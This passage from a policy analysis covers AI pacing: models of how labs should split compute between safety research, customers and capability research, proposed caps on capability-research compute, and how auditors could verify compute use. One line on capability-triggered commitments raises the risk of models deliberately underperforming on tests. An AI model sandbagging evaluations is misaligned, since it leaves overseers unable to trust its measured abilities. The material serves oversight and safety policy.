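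That 73 percent includes free users, internal use and safety research. The estimate from Tom's Hardware was at least 66 percent for training, research and internal use combined, and subtracting Anthropic's figure for safety leaves 62 percent. This is just below the share at which capability research should always be the one to give up compute. Even so, customers would be the better source only if they could use nearly all the freed compute. OpenAI's research share was about half in 2025, close to Gan's baseline, so for OpenAI the answer still depends on how much of the freed compute customers could use.

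Customers could probably use much more compute, at least at first. Anthropic's filing reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. However, clusters built for training might serve customers badly.

How customers value services matters more than any other assumption. Gan cites estimates that demand for tokens falls by slightly more than 1 percent when their price rises by 1 percent. In his model, this implies that the value of extra compute to customers falls far more quickly than it would under a square root. Customers would then care much more about the compute they have now than about the abundance they would get later, so the compute should come from capability research in every case. The estimates cover only short-run responses, and customers may find more uses for cheap AI over several years. Still, they are closer to evidence than the square root, which Gan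 chose for convenience. Together with the labs' research shares, they make it more likely that a lab like Anthropic should take the compute from capability research.

Epoch AI notes that labs may not control the machines that cloud companies use to sell the labs' models. These machines made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. A lab might use 45 percent of its compute to serve customers, with 10 of those 45 points on machines it doesn't control. If it had to take 21 points from customers, all 21 would come from the 35 points serving its direct customers, who would lose 60 percent of their compute.

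### Why safety should come first

The timing of extra safety compute matters about as much as who gives it up. If the lab keeps 14.8 percent of its compute in safety throughout and takes the increase from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it instead puts 26 percent into safety for roughly the first 12 months and then returns to 5 percent, customers lose the same amount of services, but the probability falls to 52 percent. Gan's best plan for taking compute from customers starts with more than a third of compute in safety and gradually cuts this to 5 percent by month 15, which lowers the probability to 51 percent.

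Early knowledge is valuable because it protects against all later danger, and at full speed 88 percent of the danger comes after the first 12 months. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early. By month 18 the lab has eight times as much compute as at the start and its models are ten times as good, so the same share of compute is worth about nine times as much to customers as it was at the start.

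If the cap on lost services is high enough, the lab should also slow capability research, mostly early on. An early slowdown delays every later model while the current ones are still fairly safe. If customers could lose up to 69 percent of services and could use all the freed compute, the best plan that included research cuts would lower the probability of catastrophe to 21 percent, compared with 30 percent for the best plan that took compute only from customers. Under the 11.5 percent cap, research cuts lower the probability by less than one percentage point. Gan's finding that compute from customers can support almost all the useful safety work therefore depends on a low cap on lost services.

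*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a more extreme plan, in which the lab does only safety research for the first year and delays capability research. If compute quadruples in that year, the lab can then follow the full-speed schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and could put the rest into safety. This would leave an 8 percent probability of catastrophe even at the lowest safety productivity for which the plan works. Customers would get nothing for at least two years and lose 13 percent of the services they would have received over five. By comparison, the 11.5 percent cap in the allocation model amounts to less than 0.4 percent of five-year services.

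Older growth models imply the opposite timing. Gan contrasts his result with Charles Jones's 2016 model, which divides research between raising consumption and saving lives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In both, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer, so society should gradually shift toward safety. In Gan's model, the regulator values a unit of service the same whenever customers receive it, and the danger ends with the takeoff period, so the lab should work on safety first.

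Those models describe whole societies becoming richer, so they may be a poor guide to what one lab's customers want over 18 months. But the estimates of token demand suggest that customers' gains from extra compute do shrink quickly, which weakens the argument that little is lost by giving up compute early. The other argument for acting early, that knowledge protects only against future danger, doesn't depend on how anyone values services.

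### The headline risks come from assumed risks

Gan's main result is that front-loading safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent at full speed to 51 percent. If the full-speed probability is 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. In both cases, front-loading removes about half of the cumulative danger. That fraction depends mostly on how productive safety research is, which Gan acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* nobody has measured in units of danger.

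Gan based the productivity on the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside risk assessment, with a government limit on risk, could lower the probability from 75 to 40 percent. His model has no such system, so he assumed that a 12-month pause at the start, with ordinary safety work continuing, would achieve the same reduction. The best plan that takes compute from customers would leave the probability at 58 percent if the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, and at 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30 percent.

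Nothing we know about safety research rules out much worse cases. For example, if safety research were a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stayed the same, a constant safety share of 14.5 percent would lower the probability only from 98 to 97 percent. The results about who should give up compute, and when, are more reliable than the probabilities because they depend on the relative sizes of the dangers, not their total.

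### If rivals keep racing

The allocation model has one regulated lab and represents its rivals only by the 12-month deadline. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan adds two competitors. Each of the three labs wants the commercial prize for finishing first and considers only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. Requiring all three to put 25 percent of their compute into safety lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent. In the single-lab model, the same share would lower it to about 46 percent if capability research kept half the compute. This may well be partly because labs race faster when racing is less dangerous. A regulator who raises the safety share may therefore also have to limit research, even if customers could supply all the extra safety compute.

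*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide resources only between speed and safety. They have no customers to take compute from, so every addition to safety slows development. If the industry's total resources stay fixed, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the risk. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects a net loss from reaching artificial general intelligence. It would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway, so it might as well try to win.

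That number also determines whether extra resources make development safer. More resources for each firm always speed up development. When there are few firms, more resources can also make it safer because firms spend some of them on safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work. With more firms than the critical number, extra resources make the outcome more dangerous. Gan's model can't capture this effect because it keeps the safety share fixed unless the regulator changes it. Together, the two models suggest that a growing supply of compute is safer with a few well-supplied labs than with many, though neither was built to measure the number of labs at which the danger begins.

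### A finish line that may not exist

Gan's baseline assumes that all danger ends once AI surpasses human scientists, because such an AI, if people still control it, can help make its successors safe. If the monthly danger instead continued at a quarter of its final level and then declined as knowledge grew, the probability of catastrophe under the constant plan would be 85 percent. If it continued at its full final level, the probability would be 99 percent. The threshold for whether customers or capability research should give up compute would barely move, because safety compute taken from either one also protects against the later danger.

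The assumption that capability research ends once the lab has built AI better than any human scientist also frees half of the lab's compute for customers. But the lab might well want to build something better still, particularly if its rivals were doing so. Capability research would then keep its compute, and customers' share would stay near 45 percent. Since that is below the 63.5 percent threshold, capability research would be the better source of extra safety compute even under Gan's other baseline assumptions.

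### Shares, amounts and spillovers

In the model, capability research speeds up as it gets more compute, but the rate of safety learning depends only on safety's share of the lab's compute. A lab that gives 5 percent of its compute to safety learns about safety no faster in month 18 than in month 1, even though it has eight times as many chips doing safety work. This assumption could be right if safety experiments have to use the lab's latest models and each new model needs more compute. It seems wrong for studies of small models, including the automated experiments that Chen and colleagues ran, which use little compute.

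Gan tests an alternative in which the part of safety learning that depends on compute grows with the square root of compute. The probability of catastrophe at full speed is then 59 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it to 35 percent. That share removes about half of the cumulative danger, compared with 37 percent in the baseline. The case for putting safety first is also weaker under this assumption, because waiting gives safety research more compute.

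The baseline also assumes that better AI makes capability research up to ten times as fast without helping safety research at all. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period before its share of compute should rise relative to customers' share, and even that might not be enough.

A regulator would have to choose a plan before knowing which of these versions was true. Gan compares fixed plans across 13 versions to find the one that raises the probability of catastrophe least compared with a plan chosen knowing the true version. In the ten versions where safety research doesn't also speed up capabilities, the increase is at most 0.3 percentage points. In the other three, it can reach 5.9 points at the baseline cap if customers can use all the freed compute.

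The loss is larger because customers lose less when safety research also improves models, so a regulator who knew it did would have given it more compute. In these versions, a unit of safety compute speeds up capabilities one fifth as much as a unit of capability research compute. Finding out whether safety research improves models would help the regulator more than finding out whether safety research is weak. A lab could probably find out sooner, too, by checking which safety results its training teams use.

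## Limiting the share of compute used for capability research

In Gan's model, a regulator sets the shares of compute. A real limit would need a rule that companies could follow and outsiders could check. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen published one for the AI Futures Project. Under it, companies would first report how they use their compute and then move much of it from capability research to other uses.

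### From disclosure to reallocation

The proposal has five steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip and the hours used.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100e-hours, and sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else. AI does some of the sorting and people do the rest.
3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks.
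4. An independent auditor checks the report.
5. The company lowers the share that goes to capability research.

The first four steps don't slow anything down by themselves. An example from Dean and Larsen shows what the fifth could do:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
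| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows count against the limit, and together they fall from 66 to 20 percent. Customers get 32 of the 46 points freed, while safeguard classifiers and safety research get 7 each. All three grow about 2.7-fold, so the plan doesn't favor safety research over customers. If safety learning responds to compute as Gan assumes, it would speed up by about a third.

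The 20 percent figure is only an example. Dean and Larsen's website has a slider for choosing a faster or slower pace, and they say they aren't very confident in any detail of the plan.

### What a one-time cut buys

If research speed depends on the square root of compute, a cut from 66 to 20 percent leaves capability research at

$$\sqrt{\frac{20}{66}} \approx 55\%$$

of its former speed. But the company keeps adding chips. Capability research gets back to its old amount of compute once the whole fleet is 3.3 times as large. That takes about 10 months if the fleet grows fourfold a year, or 13 months if it grows threefold.

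This recovery time also limits the total delay. If compute grows fourfold a year, a company under the cap has as much compute for capability research as it would have had 10 months earlier without the cap. It also keeps everything it learned before the cap began. It therefore can't fall more than about 10 months behind where it would have been without the cap, however strongly research depends on compute, unless the cap also reduces its staff or funding. Halving the cap from 20 to 10 percent would raise this limit by only six months.

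### The one-year estimate

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress happen in months. Cutting capability research's share from 66 to 15 percent could delay progress by at most 13 months if total computing power grows fourfold a year, or 17 months if it grows 2.8-fold.

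How much of that maximum the cap achieves depends on how far away the explosion is when the cap starts. The AI Futures Project's median forecast is that AI will outperform top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks by July 2027. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the project's model and got February 2029, mainly by assuming that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a result that looks good on a test has real value. Restoring the faster improvement moved the date to June 2027, so this one assumption shifts the forecast by 20 months, more than the cap could shift it.

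The next table applies Gan's formula to the 15 percent cap, with compute growing 2.8-fold a year as in ronbodkin's model. An elasticity of 0.7 matches the AI Futures Project's estimate, cited in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

| Time left at full speed | Delay if elasticity is 0.5 | Delay if elasticity is 0.7 |
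|---|---|---|
| 6 months (to July 2027) | 5 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 11 months | 13 months |
| 25 months (to February 2029) | 13 months | 15 months |

If only six months are left, slower research accounts for about half of the estimated year. Smaller training runs, which the formula leaves out, could account for the rest. At the growth rates Cunningham and colleagues use, cutting a training run to 23 percent of its size sets a company back about seven months, or less if methods are improving faster by then. A year is therefore plausible, though somewhat optimistic if AI progresses as quickly as the AI Futures Project expects.

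Dean and Larsen think even a full year is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking control. They want governments to use the year to set up a more durable arrangement. One candidate is Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Another is Plan S, the international halt sought by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI.

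### Caps on shares, totals and single runs

A cap on the total compute for capability research works very differently from a cap on its share. The table compares them over a stretch of progress that would take 18 months at full speed, with a fleet that grows fourfold a year and an elasticity of 0.5:

| Limit on capability research | Its compute after two years, relative to the start | Delay |
|---|---|---|
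| None | 16 times | None |
| 20% of the fleet at each date | 4.8 times | 7 months |
| The amount in use at the start | The same | 14 months |
| 20% of the starting fleet | 0.3 times | 40 months |

Freezing a company's total compute would delay progress about twice as long as cutting the share it uses for capability research to 20 percent. A company with frozen compute would do more capability research than one with the reduced share for the first 10 months, and less after that.

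*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on total research compute as the first of several layered restrictions. It describes token taxes, data-center moratoriums and six-month pauses in training as unattractive ways to slow AI when used alone.

Freezing the total compute a company uses for capability research would restrict it much more than capping the percentage. Its capability share would have to fall from 66 percent to about 4 percent within two years, because it would have to use every new chip for something else. Regulators would also have to decide whether to freeze each company's total at its own starting amount, which would preserve the leader's advantage, or give every company the same amount, which would remove it. A percentage cap avoids that choice, at least formally, but still allows the largest company to do the most research.

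A cap on the size of single training runs is easier to state but restricts less, since most research compute seems to go to experiments. Better methods would also keep improving models trained in runs of a fixed size. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that each year of better methods improves models as much as using about 3.5 times the training compute would, so a company limited to the same size of run would still build noticeably stronger models. The estimate uses a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at about the same slope, so comparing families shows how much of the difference in time horizon comes from methods.

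### Other ways to slow research

Dean and Larsen argue that any plan that slows AI has to either reduce an input to AI development or make developers use their inputs less efficiently. A ban on models that reason in a form people can't read would do the latter. Lifland sorts pacing plans by what triggers them, which safeguards they require, which inputs they restrict, and what someone would have to verify.

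The AI Futures Project's August plan set minimums instead of a maximum. Companies would use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. The project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would. If the elasticity of research speed to compute is 0.5, a company that had used 66 percent of its compute for capability research would then do that research at 39 percent of its former speed. Companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that tried to pass off capability research as safety research would pay for it and share the benefits with its competitors. Publication could also make the safety research worse, because companies wouldn't want to use their best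 methods in it. The project would therefore start the safety minimum at perhaps 5 percent and raise it once the system worked.

The same plan includes a delay before companies can use new models in their own research, perhaps until nine months after training ends. The AI Futures Project expects this to allow faster progress than the compute minimums while AI is weak and slower progress once it is strong. If AI isn't speeding up research much, using an older model slows a company only slightly, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is near have less reason to object. The public would also usually get a model before its developer could use it to build the next one. But auditors would have to decide which uses of AI count as AI research.

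The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer to limit danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might allow about 1 percent per month. With three companies at that limit, the combined chance would reach 40 percent after 17 months. The project calls this limit enormously high by ordinary standards. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The advantage of limiting risk directly is that a company could progress faster by being safer, for example by choosing a less efficient design that people understand better. However, nobody can measure the risk, and companies would press the assessors for low estimates.

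Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure for pacing AI development. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Companies could agree not to go below a certain loss until they had better safeguards. Unlike a limit on compute, this would also cover improvements from better methods. But the loss doesn't reflect what a model learns after pretraining. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Companies also divide text into tokens in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft was able to publish a comparable score because it divides text the same way as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test text.

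Other plans, such as the Institute for Progress's, take effect only once AI reaches a certain level. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the institute's Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to prepare now, because the direct risks could be serious and a political backlash could produce bad policy, such as broad bans on new data centers. They aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, so they recommend only measures that would have small downsides, or clear benefits, even if the risks never appeared. A company could also promise, for example, to give 25 percent of its compute to safety once its models reached a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies give up little until then, so such promises are easier to get, but they also give companies a reason to make their models underperform on the test. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors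 could probably detect this by training the models further on the tested tasks.

MIRI's halt would go furthest and wouldn't depend on finding the right percentage. It would also be the hardest to agree on.

### How strong is the case that AI research will accelerate?

The case for pacing depends on AI soon doing much of AI research, and on capabilities then growing faster than people can learn to control them. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarizes the dispute over whether this will happen. The writer Ramez Naam argued in September that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research, and that diminishing returns make each further speedup harder to achieve. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model and concluded that new ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find.

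METR's later report on Anthropic found that progress there sped up in late 2025, and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this because METR relied on private data and on Anthropic's own index of capability. The report is still the most direct evidence so far, and it weakens Naam's claim that nothing has accelerated.

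According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take control within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Fist and colleagues accept that AI research is becoming more automated but find it less clear how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

Uncertainty about whether AI research will accelerate is a good argument for a conditional limit, if the trigger works. But faster research would leave less time to measure capability, agree on what the measurement means, and reassign the chips. Running the reporting system before the limit is triggered would remove at least the delay in reassigning the chips.

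### Efficiency gains

Better methods can offset a cut in the share of compute used for capability research. If a year of improvements has the same effect as 3.5 times as much training compute, a company would need about 11 months to make up for a cut from 66 to 20 percent, even with no new chips.

This overstates the problem, because researchers need compute to find better methods. If the cap slows their work to 55 percent of its former speed, the same gain takes about 21 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also predicts that slower growth in compute leads to proportionally slower growth in time horizons, which wouldn't happen if methods kept improving at the old rate. A cap on all capability research therefore slows progress from both larger training runs and better methods, while a cap on training runs alone barely slows the search for better methods.

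But the company does get new chips, and with its fleet growing fourfold a year as well, it would regain its old effective training compute in about seven months. A percentage set in January could therefore be too weak by autumn. The AI Futures Project proposes measuring capabilities regularly and tightening the limit if they are rising too fast. This brings back the problem of measuring capability, which compute shares were supposed to avoid, though a rough measurement might be enough to show that a cap had stopped working.

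### Stored-up compute

A company under a cap keeps accumulating chips, and it can return them to capability research when the cap ends. Suppose the cap has put a company a year behind and its fleet grows fourfold a year. It will reach every later level of capability with much more compute than it would have had without the cap. At an elasticity of 0.7, progress that would otherwise have taken a year would take about six months. The company would make up half of the delay, and would do so during the part of AI development that most worries supporters of pacing.

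Forethought objects that Plan A could lead to a faster intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. The plan would pause improvements in AI software from about 2030 while compute continued to grow, so by 2033 there would be about 100 times as much compute. If the deal collapsed then, the intelligence explosion would happen about 25 times as fast, and a year of progress would take two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, a year of progress could take less than a day.

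AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that it is unrealistic to expect companies to catch up fully after a pause, because progress in AI feeds further progress and a pause interrupts that process. In one of the two simple cases it compares, companies jump to where they would have been without the pause, and in the other they resume at the old rate. The truth is probably in between, and most of the arithmetic above also assumes a case in between, in which the company wins back half of its delay.

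The size of the jump depends heavily on how the limit ends. Governments or companies could prevent a sudden increase by raising the cap from 15 percent by a few points each month, if they still had enough control to do so. The AI Futures Project suggests altering chips so that they can run models but not train them. It also proposes that each side of its international deal be able to destroy the other's compute if the deal breaks down. It considers this less important for a limit within one country, which would be shorter and store up less compute. Stored-up compute is a serious objection to a long pause while the stock of chips grows, but a weaker one to a one-year cap followed by another agreement.

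### Delayed benefits

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes stopping or pausing AI development partly because of its "great benefits" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). If more capable AI would find cures for diseases, people will suffer or die from those diseases during any delay.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* replies that everyone could keep using today's models, and that people have barely begun to make use of them. Reallocation would help by giving customers about 2.7 times as much compute, which companies might use to serve more users, lower prices or let models work longer on each task. Not all supporters of pacing want slow progress. Dean W. Ball, who signed the employees' letter, says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that he has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster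 than today's.

These replies reduce the expected loss of benefits, but not to zero. More compute can't give an existing model abilities it lacks, and some of the largest benefits may need models that don't exist yet. Whether several months of those benefits are worth giving up depends on how much safer the delay makes the world. The delay looks clearly worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by several percentage points, but not if it only moves the same danger to a later year.

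### What people would do with the time

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* suggests using the time gained from a slowdown to address new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. Within a year, companies could better protect their models against theft and set up the audits that a longer slowdown would need.

Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to make superintelligent AI reliably safe, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks this would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but argues that safety researchers shouldn't give up technical work to campaign for it. Making AI systems that can safely do alignment research, for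 example, would be useful whether or not a slowdown lasted.

A fixed share also causes most of its delay early on. Under the 20 percent cap, with fourfold growth and an elasticity of 0.5, progress that would have taken the first six months takes almost four months longer. The next six months of progress takes about two months longer, and the six months after that takes less than a month and a half longer. The AI Futures Project would prefer more of the delay to come later, when AI is more capable, because the danger is greater then and the AI can help more with safety research.

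In Gan's model, slowing down early is better, but the model assumes that better AI doesn't speed up safety research. If safety research needs advanced models, a cap that tightens as AI improves would make better use of the delay than a constant one. Starting early would still give companies and auditors a chance to find mistakes in their system while mistakes are less dangerous.

Companies also can't postpone their progress indefinitely without losing ground to rivals that don't slow down. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute to reduce the United States' lead over China but probably not eliminate it. Slowing down while AI's capabilities are still low uses up some of that lead, leaving governments with less of it when AI becomes more dangerous.

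## Checking how compute is used

A company that cut capability research from 66 to 20 percent of its compute would have to convince rivals and governments that it had done so. The AI Futures Project calls its system of regular reports and audits "verified compute allocation disclosure" (VCAD). Dean and Larsen's plan describes the records this would require.

### From log to published figure

Each entry in the company's log gives the type of chip, the hours used and the dates. For a research job, Dean and Larsen also want the owner's name, the code and datasets, and links to any AI agent that started the job and to any further jobs that it started. For inference, the entry also records the model, the account that used it, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

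Suppose a small company runs three workloads in two weeks. Epoch AI's conversion rates count a TPUv7 as 2.3 H100e and a Trainium2 as two-thirds of one:

| Workload | Chip | Chip-hours | H100e-hours | Share of compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on a better training method | TPUv7 | 300,000 | 690,000 | 60% |
| Answering customers | Trainium2 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 35% |
| A study of how to detect deception | H100 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 5% |
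| Total | | 960,000 | 1,150,000 | 100% |

An unweighted count of chip-hours would put capability research at 31 percent, about half its weighted share. If the company's chips could have supplied 1,250,000 H100e-hours in those two weeks, 100,000 were idle, and capability research used 55 percent of capacity. Logged and idle hours must add up to capacity, so an auditor who knows how many chips the company has can tell whether entries are missing.

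The conversion rates also affect the result. Counting a TPUv7 as 2 H100e would lower capability research from 60 to 57 percent of the compute used, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the rates they use. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities in the accounting could create loopholes. They also want standards that don't discourage companies from reducing risk. A rule that counted monitoring AI agents as capability research, for example, would give companies a reason to monitor them less.

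The published report would give the shares, the method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to come up. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the chance that all 30 draws would miss it is

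$$0.9^{30} \approx 4\%$$

If only 2 percent did, the chance would be 55 percent. The sample would usually expose a large misclassification if the descriptions were accurate, but it would often miss a small one.

Dean and Larsen would first put these reports in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. They would later move the reports to documents where false statements have more serious consequences, such as financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if they could be liable for them.

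Anthropic says it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but no outsider saw the original schedule to check this against. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of this latest delay but accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company's stock-market filing also mentions a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

### How much error a limit can tolerate

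Dean and Larsen consider their basic method "not sufficiently robust" to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to evade a real limit. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to evade it. This figure is their judgment about a design, since no lab is known to have built such a system.

Whether 6 percent is acceptable depends on the limit. If it means 6 percent of all the company's compute, and research speed depends on the square root of research compute, the effects are:

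| Reported share for capability research | Highest true share | Extra research compute | Extra research speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 72% | 9% | 4% |
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 14% |
| 5% | 11% | 120% | 48% |

If the fleet grows fourfold a year, an error of this size would reduce the longest delay that a 20 percent cap could cause from about 10 months to 8, which seems tolerable. The same error would be a serious problem for the AI Futures Project's August plan, which leaves only 5 percent for capability research, because a company could do more than twice as much capability research as it reported. A stricter limit therefore needs a more accurate audit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats how certain an inspector must be as a political question.

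### Limits that don't mention compute

Lifland argues that nearly every way of slowing AI, short of switching the chips off, depends on verified records of compute. Even a rule that only requires safeguards has to restrict a company that lacks them, for example by stopping its large training runs. To enforce any such restriction, auditors must be able to confirm that the company's known chips are doing what it claims and that it has no hidden ones.

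A rule that makes a lab wait before using a new model in its own research is a good test of this argument, because it isn't written in terms of compute. Anthropic adopted such a rule in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work is exempt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits on AI's role in building its successors as a principle for legislation. Tech Trenches reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at every frontier lab.

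To check the 14 days, an auditor would need the date when training ended, the model and time of every internal job, and a complete list of the company's chips. Because safety work is exempt, the auditor would also need to know what each job was for. All of this is in Dean and Larsen's log or the company's inventory. The auditor wouldn't need to weight the chips or calculate shares, and Lifland agrees that publishing the shares isn't essential. His argument therefore holds for the records but not for the whole disclosure.

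The delay is in one respect harder to verify than a cap. A company would need a large part of its fleet to exceed a cap by much, but it can do a lot of research with a finished model on far fewer chips. In a fleet of 2.5 million H100e, a 6 percent error in the compute totals could hide 150,000 H100e. An auditor checking a delay would probably learn more from the list of people and agents with permission to use the new model than from those totals.

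### Why the total is easier to check than its purpose

AI chips are physical objects, and organizations outside the lab also have records of them. A supplier knows how many it sold, a cloud company knows how many it rented out, and a utility knows how much electricity the site used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that inspectors can measure compute by operations per second, memory or the number of connected devices.

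The purpose of a calculation leaves much less evidence outside the lab. Chips do much the same arithmetic whether researchers are testing a way to detect deception or a way to make a model better at mathematics. The difference is in the code, the data and what researchers do with the results. To learn the purpose, an inspector therefore needs the lab's records, or people inside the lab who can ask.

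| Evidence | What it can show | What exists in 2026 | What remains a design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' records | How many chips a lab rented, and for how long | Billing records, and reports under some export rules | Regular reports of each lab's total across all its providers |
| Chip-level monitoring | Where chips are, and perhaps what kind of work they do | Nvidia's tracking software | Trusted proof of what ran on a chip |
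| Power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly at what scale | Utility meters | Meter readings that go to an AI inspector |
| Satellite images | Whether a large data center exists and how far construction has got | Commercial images, which Epoch AI uses in tracking large sites | An agreed system for finding undeclared sites |
| Evaluators inside companies | What the work is for | METR's team at Anthropic | Auditors with legal powers at every lab |

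Cloud records are the easiest to obtain, but each provider has records only of the computing power it supplies. Calculating Anthropic's total would require records from at least Amazon, Google and SpaceX. Some of these companies compete with Anthropic, so an outside auditor would have to combine the records. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying The Stack* (2026) proposes a permanent role for third parties in overseeing AI deployments. The firm helped design and set up a compliance system for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and acknowledges its interest in the proposal. The paper does not settle how to accredit the overseers, prevent conflicts of interest or decide who is liable for mistakes. Using auditors to check compute reports would raise the same problems.

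Power readings are hard to convert into compute without knowing which chips a site uses. One hundred megawatts would run about 53,000 H100e at the efficiency of OpenAI's fleet in 2023, but about 91,000 at its 2025 efficiency. Satellite images can show that a building exists, but not which chips are inside.

Outsiders who combine such evidence with company statements get only rough estimates of a company's total compute. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 runs from 28 percent below its median estimate to 25 percent above it. With evidence of this quality, outsiders could detect a very large undeclared data center, but they couldn't confirm a company's total to within 6 percent.

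### Proof without handing over the records

The Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad, but tracking a chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. Several research groups want to verify that use directly. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a field that is now developing pilots, and gives examples of claims that a lab might prove, such as that certain chips only run models and don't train them, or that they are running a particular model that has passed agreed tests.

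The second claim would help an auditor verify a delay in internal use. The first would be less useful for checking a cap on capability research than it seems, because much of that research consists of running models inside the lab, and an auditor would still need to know whose requests the chips were processing.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, proposes a way to check workloads without giving the inspector a lab's secrets:

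1. Devices on the data center's network record evidence of what the chips are doing.
2. The lab keeps the evidence and gives the inspector a signed hash of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the evidence.
3. The inspector later selects some of the records at random, and the lab has to produce the originals.
4. A secure computer that both sides trust examines them and releases only an answer in an agreed form, such as whether the workload matched its description.

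Inspectors could add such a system to existing data centers without waiting for a new generation of chips. But the system depends on knowing where the data centers are, so satellite images, sales records and power data would still be necessary. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft of the same idea, says that undeclared data centers are an important problem the design doesn't solve, and that the solution will probably be more political than technical. Fist and colleagues want the US government to speed up work on verification so that parties who distrust each other could make agreements at all.

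### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators with access to a lab's staff and systems are the most direct source of evidence about what the lab uses its compute for. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-level access. Six people have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, although the company can remove some kinds of information, including customer data and some details of model design. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the content, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

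Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. This objection is weaker for an audit of compute than for a general safety review, because a small team could examine a random sample and the few largest projects.

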